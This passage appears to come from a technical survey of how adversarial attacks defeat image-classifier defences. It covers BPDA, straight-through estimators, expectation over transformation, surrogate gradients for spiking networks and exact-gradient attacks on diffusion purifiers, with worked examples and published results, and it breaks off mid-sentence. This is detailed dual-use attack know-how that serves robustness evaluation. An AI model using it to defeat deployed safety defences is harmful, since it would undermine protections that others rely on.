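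For example, rounding each pixel to the nearest tenth before the four-pixel classifier, whose margin is m = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.8, makes the true input gradient zero. The straight-through estimator gives (−0.76, 0.38, −1.13, 0.76), the same gradient as without rounding. PGD with a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.04 then proceeds as follows.

| Step | Pixels | Pixels after rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
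| 0 | (0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.44, 0.46, 0.54) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48, 0.42, 0.58) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) | −0.3 |

The first step has no effect on the output, but the second moves all four pixels across a rounding boundary and changes the label. Rounding makes this input easier to attack because it enlarges the change once a pixel has crossed the boundary. Any budget above 0.05 is enough, whereas without rounding the attacker would need more than 0.0625.

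The same method works on the inactive ReLU unit h = max(0, 400(x₂ − x₁)) at x = (0.6, 0.5). Replacing its slope of 0 with 1 on the backward pass gives a derivative of (−400, 400). Changing each coordinate by 0.06 in the direction of its derivative raises the unit's output from 0 to 8, above the threshold of 4 at which the label changes.

BPDA is not guaranteed to succeed, because the direction it computes is usually not the exact gradient of any function. Athalye and colleagues found that it often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly wrong, but that the errors matter little over many steps if g is similar enough to s. They also found that BPDA can improve the gradient of a network that is already differentiable.

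### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018 to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value x with a list of l zeros and ones:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1 to l

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.68 becomes 1111110000. Each entry is a step function of the pixel, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

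Athalye and colleagues used this smooth stand-in on the backward pass:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding each entry of τ̂ up to a whole number gives τ. (Their paper prints a floor function, which rounds down and would turn almost every entry into zero.) The slope of τ̂ₖ is 1 when the pixel is above level k and 0 when it is below, so the surrogate derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel is

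∂L/∂x ≈ Σ ∂L/∂τₖ, with the sum over all levels k/l below x

Suppose the derivatives of the loss with respect to the ten entries are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. For the pixel of 0.68, the first six add up to 0.9, so the attacker raises the pixel's value. A budget of 0.031 allows a value of 0.711, which switches on the seventh entry. That entry's derivative is 0.5, so switching it on should raise the loss.

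The stand-in is crude because it used the first six entries to choose a direction, although the attacker could change only the seventh. This works if neighbouring entries tend to affect the loss in the same way, which is plausible because they encode similar brightness levels. A stand-in whose slope is concentrated around the pixel's current value would give more weight to the sixth and seventh entries.

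The crude version was good enough. Buckman and colleagues had tested their defence with their own attack, LS-PGA, which searches over the discrete codes. The table compares LS-PGA with BPDA on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

| Network | Robust accuracy under LS-PGA | Robust accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

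Without adversarial training, BPDA left only 1% accuracy even at half the budget, so the encoding gave no measurable protection. The adversarially trained network with the encoding did worse than one trained on PGD examples without it, which kept about 50% accuracy at the full budget, 20 percentage points more. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded network had trained against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, and so never adapted to a stronger one.

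In Buckman and colleagues' own results, adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network had already reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under LS-PGA. The adversarially trained Inception v3 showed the same warning sign.

### Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression

Some defences try to remove adversarial perturbations by processing the image. Guo and colleagues tested five such transformations on ImageNet in 2018, including JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixels to a few brightness levels. Their strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy under attack, and the white-box attacks they tried failed.

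Both steps are natural candidates for the straight-through estimator because they are meant to leave the picture looking much the same. Even a reduction to 3 bits, or eight evenly spaced levels, changes each pixel by at most about 0.07. Athalye and colleagues bypassed both steps by treating them as the identity on the backward pass.

They do not give separate success rates for the two. In their main result, the attack reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence to 0% and produced the chosen wrong label every time, at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The most elaborate transformations, which rebuild parts of the image, are random as well as non-differentiable, so the attack on them also had to average over the randomness.

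### Why the forward pass usually has to stay exact

The attacker could also use the smooth function g for both passes in a copy of the network, attack the copy, and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the original. Athalye and colleagues found this "completely ineffective" against the PixelDefend defence and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

PixelDefend replaces each image with a similar one that is more probable according to a generative model, a network trained to model the distribution of images. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced that to 9%. If the attacker replaces PixelDefend with the identity in both passes, the attack finds a perturbation that fools the undefended classifier, and PixelDefend then removes it. BPDA keeps PixelDefend in the forward pass, so it computes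 the loss on the processed image. While PixelDefend still removes the perturbation, the loss stays low and the attack continues.

With thermometer encoding, the two-way copy gives the classifier inputs it was never trained on. For a pixel of 0.68, the classifier in the deployed network receives 1111110000, while in the two-way copy it receives (0.58, 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18, 0.08, 0, 0, 0, 0). The classifier's output and gradient for these fractions may be largely unrelated to those for a real code.

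Yet Brendel and Bethge lowered the gain in both passes and defeated a saturated sigmoid network. One likely reason is that their change distorts the forward pass less, because each unit's output for a given input stays on the same side of one half. They also used a single FGSM step, whereas an attack that takes hundreds of steps on a copy has far more chances to end at an input where the copy and the original disagree.

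An exact forward pass can be a disadvantage when the network is saturated. BPDA does not change the factor ∇ℓ(v), so if the softmax output is so close to one-hot that this factor rounds to zero, the gradient stays zero whatever surrogate derivative is used in the hidden layers. Lowering the gain in both passes moves the hidden outputs towards one half, which tends to shrink the gap between the logits and so restore this factor too.

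In a one-way version of gain lowering, the attacker computes σ(z) on the forward pass, uses the slope gσ(gz)(1 − σ(gz)) on the backward pass, and divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. For the single-unit example with z = 40 and g = 0.05, the hidden-unit change alone gives the same gradient as the two-way version, (2.1, −2.1), because the two-way version's altered output has no later layer to affect. Brendel and Bethge did not report comparing the two versions on a whole network, so it is unclear whether altering the forward pass helped or hurt their attack.

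### Binarised networks and k-winners-take-all

Some networks are discontinuous for reasons unrelated to security. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) studies binarised networks, which have binary weights and use the sign function as their activation. The sign function makes the input gradient zero because it is flat on both sides of its jump. The binary weights do not contribute to this, since they are constants during an attack.

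Developers face the same problem when they train such a network, and they usually solve it with a straight-through estimator. A common version passes the gradient through unchanged if the unit's input is between −1 and 1 and blocks it otherwise. An attacker who runs ordinary backpropagation in the developer's code therefore gets this surrogate derivative. If most units have inputs outside that range, most of the gradient is still missing, and the attacker needs a surrogate that is nonzero over a wider range.

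The literature disagrees about whether binarised networks are more robust. Galloway and colleagues were among the first to test them, in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017). According to *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for such networks, they said randomness improved robustness, and later work showed that this kind of robustness was false. *ARBiBench* also cites Vemparala and colleagues, who found binarised networks more resilient than their full-precision counterparts, and Lin and colleagues, who found quantised networks easier to attack, particularly above 3 bits. Gupta and Ajanthan's results suggest that studies may disagree partly because a comparison can measure gradient masking if it does not first repair the gradient. Their networks with binary weights looked robust under ordinary PGD, but rescaling the logits was enough to break them.

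Xiao and colleagues proposed the k-winners-take-all activation as a defence in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019). It keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes it discontinuous by design. With k = 1, outputs of (0.90, 0.85, 0.30) become (0.90, 0, 0). If a small change to the image raises the second output to 0.91, the result jumps to (0, 0.91, 0).

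The slope here is 1 for the winning unit, which is exactly right until a different unit wins and the output jumps. The computed gradient therefore has an ordinary size but is valid only over a tiny distance, so the attacker needs information about what happens beyond the next jump. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke the defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by estimating the slope from the loss at many nearby points.

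### Spiking networks

The choice of surrogate derivative matters most in spiking networks, because the forward pass contains a jump in every unit at every time step. In a common type of unit, the potential V follows

V(t + 1) = λV(t) + (1 − λ) · input

When V exceeds a threshold, the unit outputs 1, called a spike, and V resets to zero. Otherwise the unit outputs 0. The network typically runs for four or eight time steps per image, so errors in the surrogate derivative can build up across time steps as well as layers.

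The supplement to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* derives a surrogate for such a jump. It takes the difference between the unit's outputs at V + zδ and V − zδ, where z is a random number and δ a constant, multiplies it by z/(2δ), and averages the result over z. If z comes from a standard normal distribution, the average is a bell curve centred on the threshold. This curve is also the slope of the step after blurring it with a normal distribution of standard deviation δ. The derivation does not determine δ, which sets the curve's width.

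The width of the surrogate derivative has a very large effect. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) attacked one adversarially trained spiking network using FGSM with a budget of 8/255, changing only the surrogate derivative between attacks. The network's accuracy on clean images was 87.4%. A triangular surrogate is highest at the threshold and falls to zero at a set distance on either side.

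| Surrogate derivative | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Triangle, reaching 0.25 from the threshold | 81.3% |
| Triangle, reaching 0.5 | 44.2% |
| Triangle, reaching 1 (the one used in training) | 38.8% |
| Triangle, reaching 2 | 54.5% |
| Triangle, reaching 3 | 67.6% |
| Straight-through estimator | 85.8% |
| Best single surrogate (exponential) | 34.3% |
| All 19 backward rules, counting any success | 27.8% |

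A narrow triangle gives most units no gradient, while a wide one gives nearly equal weight to units close to firing and units the attacker cannot realistically switch. The straight-through estimator is the extreme case of a wide surrogate, and it makes the attack almost useless. The estimator works for JPEG compression because the compressed image resembles the original, but a spike of 0 or 1 does not resemble the potential that produced it.

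No single surrogate is best for every image either. Combining all of them lowered robust accuracy by another 6.5 percentage points, so the other surrogates succeeded on about a fifth of the images where the best one had failed. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) reports a similar pattern for SNN-RAT, a spiking defence. Its accuracy under FGSM was 45.0% with the surrogate from training, 36.9% with the best single alternative and 32.8% with a combination. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogates on several spiking networks and also found that the choice "hugely impacts" the attack, although earlier work had found that it matters little for training. The worst surrogate differed between experiments.

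Instead of trying many fixed widths, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, choose one for each unit, image and time step. Their default surrogate is

g(u) = α / (2[1 + (παu/2)²])

where u is the distance from the potential to the threshold and a larger α makes the curve narrower. The area under the whole curve is 1. They measure how far the gradient has vanished at u by the share of this area that lies closer to the threshold than u does:

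G(u) = (2/π) · arctan(πα|u|/2)

For an exact step, G is 1 everywhere except at the threshold. They want α to be as large as possible, to stay close to the real step, while keeping the average of G below a limit A. Because G flattens out as |u| grows, its average is at most its value at the average |u|. It is therefore enough to set

α = (2/π) · tan(πA/2) / (average |u|)

With A = 0.87, this is about 3.07 divided by the average distance. A unit that usually stays within about 0.1 of its threshold gets α ≈ 31, and one that is usually about 1 away gets α ≈ 3.1. If the second unit had the first unit's narrow curve, its surrogate derivative at a distance of 1 would be about 0.007 instead of 0.06. The attack keeps a running average of |u| for each unit and updates α at every iteration. It also widens the curve slightly when |u| fluctuates a lot.

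The table gives attack success rates on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different types of spiking unit. All the attacks used the step-size rule from AutoAttack and a budget of 8/255. PDSG is the surrogate from *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, and HART is a method that combines the rate and timing of spikes.

| Type of unit | PDSG | HART | Surrogate from training | Adaptive width |
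|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky (the type described above) | 69.3% | 77.2% | 75.4% | 84.1% |
| Without leak | 68.9% | 64.1% | 75.4% | 86.5% |
| Parallel (no reset, learned thresholds) | 69.5% | 44.7% | 78.5% | 97.3% |

An evaluator who used only HART would rank the network of parallel units as the most robust of the three, although it is the easiest to break. HART's derivation assumes a particular type of unit, while the adaptive method needs only the distance to the threshold. However, HART was slightly stronger than the adaptive method on a network that turns pixels into random spikes.

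Wang and colleagues chose the best value of A for each network but ran PDSG with its published settings. This tuning is legitimate in an attack, because every success is a real adversarial example however the attacker found it, but it makes the comparison between methods less even. A fairer comparison is with a single fixed width, which they also tuned for each network. With their own step-size rule, the best fixed width succeeded on 84.0% of attempts against the leaky network, and the adaptive width succeeded on 88.4%. So most of the advantage over older methods on that network seems to come from choosing the width well, and a smaller part from adapting it.

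PDSG did worse here than the plain surrogate from training, contrary to what its developers had reported. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons stopped after ten iterations and so favored methods that start quickly. In their tests, success rates were still rising slightly after 1,000 iterations. This weakens a check by Schmolli and colleagues, who saw robust accuracy fall only from 27.9% to 25.4% between 10 and 40 steps and took this as evidence against misleading gradients. A small drop over 30 extra steps does not rule out a larger one with several hundred steps or a better surrogate.

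Some defences for spiking networks target the surrogate derivative directly. *MPD-SGR* (2025) trains the network to keep fewer potentials in the region where the surrogate is nonzero, on the theory that a smaller surrogate derivative means a smaller robustness error. The idea is close to that of the 2017 saturation defence and has the same ambiguity, because it weakens any attack that uses the training surrogate, whether or not the units have become harder to switch. The surrogate is not part of the deployed network, so an attacker can choose a wider one.

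### A defence with a straight-through estimator built in

BPDA assumes that the exact forward pass gives the attack useful feedback. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a defence where this assumption is doubtful. An ordinary classifier first labels every image in a batch. For each label, the defence averages the internal features of the images that received it and mixes this average with a stored average from the training data. It then assigns each image to the class whose mixed average is nearest to the image's own features.

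The labelling step uses hard labels on the forward pass and softmax probabilities on the backward pass, so the network already contains a form of BPDA, and ordinary backpropagation gives an attacker a nonzero gradient. But when a small perturbation changes an image's first label, the image is counted in a different average, and both the old and new averages change abruptly. In a batch of 64 images and ten classes, each average covers only about six images, so the change can be large, and a gradient computed beforehand may be of little use afterwards.

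Wang therefore attacks two surrogate networks and tests the resulting adversarial examples on the real one. The first surrogate is the ordinary classifier, whose labels determine the averages. The second is the full defence with softmax probabilities on both the forward and backward passes. This kind of two-pass replacement failed against PixelDefend, but it is more promising here because the soft version keeps the whole structure of the defence and removes only the jumps. Wang also runs the gradient-free Square Attack and reports the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves.

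An early version of the defence, without the stored averages, had no real robustness, and the ordinary classifier was a perfect surrogate for attacking it. The final version does appear to help. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, it raised the robust accuracy of four published networks by between 1.6 and 5.6 percentage points. For the strongest of them, robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

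A difference in attack strength could explain these small gains. Attacks on the original networks used their exact gradients, whereas the surrogate attacks on the defended versions had to transfer. Wang also used only a quarter of the test images and 40 steps per attack, and does not report how much each surrogate contributed. A stronger test would be an independent attack that combines the hard forward pass with several surrogate derivatives, as in the spiking evaluations.

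## Averaging over randomness and shortening long computations

Surrogate derivatives help when a step in the computation has no useful gradient. Even when every step has one, a defence can mislead an attacker if it is random or runs a long inner computation. Exact gradients through a long computation may also need more memory than the attacker has. Diffusion-based purification, a popular recent defence, is both random and long to compute.

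### Expectation over Transformation

Suppose a defence in front of the four-pixel classifier randomly sets each pixel to zero with probability 1/2 and doubles the pixels it keeps. The defended classifier predicts from the average margin over many random draws. Doubling keeps each pixel's average value unchanged, so the average margin at x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) is still 0.5.

A single draw gives the attacker no information about the pixels it removes. If the draw keeps only the first two pixels, FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes only those two. The average margin falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, to 0.2, and the label stays correct. With ten draws, the chance that every pixel survives at least once is 99.6%. FGSM on the averaged gradient then changes all four pixels and lowers the average margin to −0.3.

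In general, let t be the random transformation and P(t) its probability. The attacker wants to raise the expected loss:

F(x) = E[L(t(x), y)] = Σ P(t)·L(t(x), y)

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. If P(t) does not depend on x, then

∇F(x) = Σ P(t)·∇L(t(x), y) = E[∇L(t(x), y)]

The gradient of the expectation is therefore the expectation of the gradients. The attacker estimates it by drawing k transformations, backpropagating through the classifier and each transformation, and averaging:

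∇F(x) ≈ (1/k)·Σ ∇L(tᵢ(x), y)

This method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The estimate is unbiased but can be noisy. If one entry of the gradient has standard deviation σ across draws, its average over k draws has standard deviation σ/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

The noise matters most for pixels with a weak effect. Suppose a pixel's true derivative is one tenth of σ and the errors follow a normal distribution. The estimate then has the wrong sign 46% of the time with one draw, 38% with 10, 16% with 100 and 0.08% with 1,000. PGD can tolerate many wrong signs because it takes new draws at every step and the errors partly cancel. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) measures this noise, for example by counting how often the sign of a single draw's gradient matches the sign of the mean gradient.

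Ten random draws per attack step are often enough to average over a defense's randomness. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) studied networks that label every pixel in an image. Random transformations of the input seemed to protect these networks, but the protection disappeared when the attack averaged over ten draws and used a straight-through estimator for the non-differentiable parts.

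### Random resizing

Xie and colleagues proposed a randomised defence for ImageNet classifiers in 2018. It rescales a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position within a border of zeros to make it 331 × 331. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack optimised the perturbation over a small, fixed set of these combinations. Inception v3 still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible.

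Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set. EOT draws new combinations at every step, so it does not need to go through all of them. With a budget of 0.031, it reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% and produced the chosen wrong label every time. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, so lucky draws do not explain the result.

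### Stochastic activation pruning and its erratum

Stochastic activation pruning, or SAP, puts the randomness inside the network. Dhillon and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as an addition to an already trained classifier. In a layer with m neurons and outputs h₁ to h_m, SAP makes r random draws with replacement, choosing neuron j with probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hᵢ|

It keeps the output of every neuron drawn at least once and sets the others to zero. It therefore keeps neuron j with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, and it divides each kept output by qⱼ so the average output is unchanged.

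The designers tested SAP only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with PGD, averaging ten gradients per step. They also had to fix a numerical problem caused by dividing by values of qⱼ close to zero. They reported that SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

The original attack on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) targeted a weakened version of the defence. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explained that SAP averages its output over many forward passes, but Carlini's reimplementation did not. Without averaging, the network had to draw r = 2m samples in a layer of m neurons, instead of the recommended r = m, to reach its published clean accuracy of about 83%. In a wide layer, this raises the chance that SAP keeps a neuron with an average-sized activation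 from 63% to 86%.

Dhillon and Carlini corrected both settings, averaging over 100 passes, and reran the 2018 attack. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time. A transfer attack that computed perturbations on the same network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time. The transfer attack's higher success rate was a clear sign of masking, as it was with the adversarially trained Inception v3.

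The transfer result also led to a corrected attack, which keeps SAP in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if no neurons had been dropped, a form of BPDA. This attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031, which confirmed the 2018 conclusion despite the error in the original experiment.

Averaging alone may have failed because the derivation of EOT assumes that the probabilities of the random draws do not depend on the input. SAP's do, because a neuron with a larger output is more likely to survive. The average output of neuron j is qⱼ·(hⱼ/qⱼ) = hⱼ, whose derivative with respect to hⱼ is 1. Backpropagation misses the change in the survival probability. If it also differentiates the division by qⱼ, then with r = m the derivative it computes, averaged over many draws, is about 0.42 for a neuron of average size and 0.05 for one a tenth that size. Removing SAP from the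 backward pass restores the correct value of 1. Dhillon and Carlini did not test this explanation, and they warn that careless use of BPDA often makes an attack worse.

They found the mistake only because both teams had published their code. They add that the need for a different value of r should have been a warning.

### Defences with an inner loop

Some defences run an optimisation every time they classify an image. Defense-GAN, also from 2018, uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers z into a realistic image. To classify x, the defence searches for the z that makes G(z) most similar to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The generator is supposed to produce only natural-looking images, so it should be unable to reproduce an adversarial perturbation.

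The search itself uses gradient descent:

zₛ₊₁ = zₛ − η·∇‖G(zₛ) − x‖²

Backpropagating through the search means multiplying together one matrix of derivatives for each step, so over many steps the gradient can vanish or explode. The designers' own attack backpropagated through the search and put no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should always have succeeded. It fooled their weakest network only 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%.

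Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop with a change of variables. Call the loop g and the classifier f, so that the defended network computes f(g(x)). The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

Then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the attacker can search over z and never has to differentiate g. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of h is the generator itself, and the attack becomes

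minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c·ℓ(G(z)) over z

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong. Backpropagation now passes through the generator only once. On MNIST, this found an adversarial example for every image, with perturbations about one and a half times as large as those needed without the defence. Natural-looking images from the generator can therefore be adversarial too.

But these images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. The condition g(h(z)) = h(z) holds only if the search finds the best z. In practice, even when the generator can produce an image exactly, the search often returns a slightly different one, which the classifier classifies correctly. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA with the identity as the stand-in for the search. This attack succeeded on only 45% of images, leaving accuracy at 55%. Defense-GAN was the one defence in their study that they broke only partly.

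The same form of BPDA worked much better against PixelDefend, reducing accuracy from 46% to 9%. PixelDefend's designers had dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required, but BPDA avoids both problems by skipping the inner loop on the backward pass. One likely reason for the difference is that PixelDefend's output must stay within a small distance of its input, so the identity is a good approximation, whereas Defense-GAN can return a noticeably different image. The comparison is not exact, because the tests used CIFAR-10 for PixelDefend and MNIST for Defense-GAN.

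### Diffusion-based purification

Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. A purifier runs only the last part of this process:

1. It adds noise to the input, x(t*) = √α·x + √(1 − α)·n, where n is Gaussian noise and α is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as t* increases.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, usually adding a little fresh noise at each.
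3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The noise is supposed to drown out the perturbation, and the model then restores a natural image. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that a larger t*, which adds more noise, lowers accuracy on clean images, but too small a t* makes the defence easier to attack.

DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind, takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10. Its designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, which would have been remarkable for a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged.

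The identity is a poor stand-in for such a purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that JPEG compression and simple blurring mostly preserve the structure of a clean image, while diffusion purifiers alter it noticeably. Exact backpropagation, however, needs a lot of memory if it stores every intermediate value. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), five denoising steps of a 2-gigabyte model can take up to 25 gigabytes.

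DiffPure therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The method needs little memory, but its gradients are only approximate, as *NADD* (2026) points out.

Checkpointing makes exact gradients affordable. On the forward pass, the program saves only the image after each denoising step and the random noise used. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time from the saved image and applying the chain rule:

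∂L/∂xₜ = (∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁

Here xₜ₋₁ is the image one denoising step after xₜ. Only one step's intermediate values are in memory at any time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this roughly doubles the running time. On their purifier, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

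### Errors in the earlier gradients

Checkpointing should give the exact gradient, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in every earlier implementation they examined.

One was a rounding error in the time value that tells the diffusion model how much noise to expect. The standard software stores this value in a different number format from the checkpointing code, so the recomputed steps did not quite match the originals. The mismatch builds up over many steps, and on a CIFAR-10 image it produced a 100% relative error in the gradient at DiffPure's usual setting. Kassis and colleagues interpret this as a gradient nearly at right angles to the true one, but a gradient that had shrunk almost to zero would give the same figure.

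Earlier code also computed the wrong gradient for guided purifiers such as GDMP, which use the original image to steer each denoising step. Each pixel affects the result through both the steering and the image being denoised, but the code ignored the steering. The resulting error was much larger than the true gradient. Including the steering requires second derivatives, because the steering is itself a gradient, and standard software does not compute them by default.

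The code for DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, had a different fault. It calculated gradients for large denoising steps but applied them to images produced by smaller steps.

Many evaluations also used too few random draws. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient 20 times for the same image and measured how much the results differed. The differences shrank as the number of draws per gradient rose to about 64, and changed little after that. This fits the 1/√k rule, since going from 64 to 128 draws removes only 29% of an error that is already small. Earlier work had typically used 10 to 20 draws per gradient.

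They then used corrected gradients to attack two purifiers on CIFAR-10. The table compares the results with published figures for the same classifier design. Each test purifies the final adversarial image once. The "coarse" method runs the purifier with fewer, larger steps while computing the attack. The earlier checkpointing result comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024).

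| Gradient used by the attack | Robust accuracy, DiffPure | Robust accuracy, GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | not given | 75.59% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | not given |
| Earlier checkpointing | 62.11% | not given |
| Coarse approximation | 48.28% | 24.53% |
| Corrected checkpointing | 48.05% | 19.53% |

The corrected attack took only 10 steps, while some other attacks took up to 100. Against DiffPure, it did no better than the coarse approximation in this test, so an attack can succeed without exact gradients if the approximation keeps the purifier's structure. The success of exact gradients also suggests that vanishing and exploding gradients were not the main obstacle here, even over 100 steps.

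### How to count a success against a random defence

A single purification is a noisy test because the same image may fool the classifier on one draw and not on the next. If an image has a 15% chance of fooling the classifier each time, an attacker who can submit it ten times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Kassis and colleagues therefore report two other measures. One counts an attack as successful if any of ten purified copies is misclassified. The other takes a majority vote over the ten, which they also propose as a better way to deploy the defence. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a larger classifier.

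| Attack | DiffPure, any of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any of ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |
| EOT, corrected gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all purifications, as EOT does, weakens the attack, because some purifications are hard to attack and their gradients interfere with the useful ones. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications instead. Kassis and colleagues reply that correct gradients make this unnecessary, and the majority-vote results mostly support them.

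They are less convincing when they dismiss DiffHammer's lead in the first column as random variation. The gap is seven percentage points, or 18 of the 256 test images. An attack that concentrates on vulnerable purifications should do best when one failure in ten is enough, although DiffHammer had no such advantage against GDMP.

Du and colleagues warn that an attack that stops at the first wrong label may have succeeded only through a lucky random draw. They instead save the finished adversarial image and classify it again using 50 new purifications. With DiffAttack's method, they measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% that DiffAttack's developers had reported. Kassis and colleagues also stop at the first success, so their robust accuracy figures may be somewhat too low.

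Exact gradients still make a large difference under the stricter test. Du and colleagues compared BPDA with exact gradients on 510 CIFAR-10 images, using 20 draws per step in both attacks.

| Purifier | Accuracy without attack | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | about 93% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete-time diffusion purifier | about 91% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based purifier | about 85% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

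The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 small, noisy steps towards images that are more probable under its model. Its designers had reported 54.9% robust accuracy under BPDA. Du and colleagues attacked a version they had retrained with smoother activation functions, so the 6.08% does not directly measure the original's robustness. On 100 ImageNet images, attacks using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 22% for one classifier and 34% for another. Its designers had reported 40.93% and 44.39%.

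Two teams using different tests both found that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is roughly 40% to 50% when the defence does not face repeated submissions, well below the original 70.64%.

### The protection that remains

The case for purification assumes that its output is always a natural image. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack with correct gradients undermines this assumption by changing which images the purifier is likely to produce. The attack changes only the input, although they describe the attacker as optimising the diffusion model's weights. Their theorem essentially applies the EOT identity to the whole chain of denoising steps.

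A missing gradient path can make a defense look much more robust than it is, as happened with MimicDiffusion. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only for steering, so gradient code that leaves out the steering gives no meaningful gradient. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of about 92%. Kassis and colleagues included the steering in the gradient and measured 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% when a single failure in 128 purifications counted as a successful attack.

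Some of the remaining protection probably comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws, and concluded that purifiers mostly evade effective attack directions and do little to remove the perturbation. Without that knowledge, an attacker needs a perturbation that works for most draws. Kassis and colleagues looked for smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together, because added noise hides these less easily than changes to individual pixels. This reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

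That attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the largest pixel change, so its results do not lower the figures for a budget of 8/255. *TARO* (2026) also measured 0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack and reports that its own purifier holds up much better.

Recent papers still differ in how thoroughly they test purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) introduces a purifier that fixes its random seed, which removes the need for EOT, but tests it with BPDA. Given how far BPDA overestimated the robustness of other purifiers, this one needs a test with exact gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) evaluates purifiers on web pages that AI agents read, using exact gradients for the denoising steps and averaging over noise. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and another's by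 15, so even an attack with exact gradients can stop too early.

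## Why a perturbation found on one network fools another

An attacker who lowers the gain of a network's sigmoids, or trains a substitute for it, computes a perturbation on one function and uses it against another. The case for expecting this to work has three premises:

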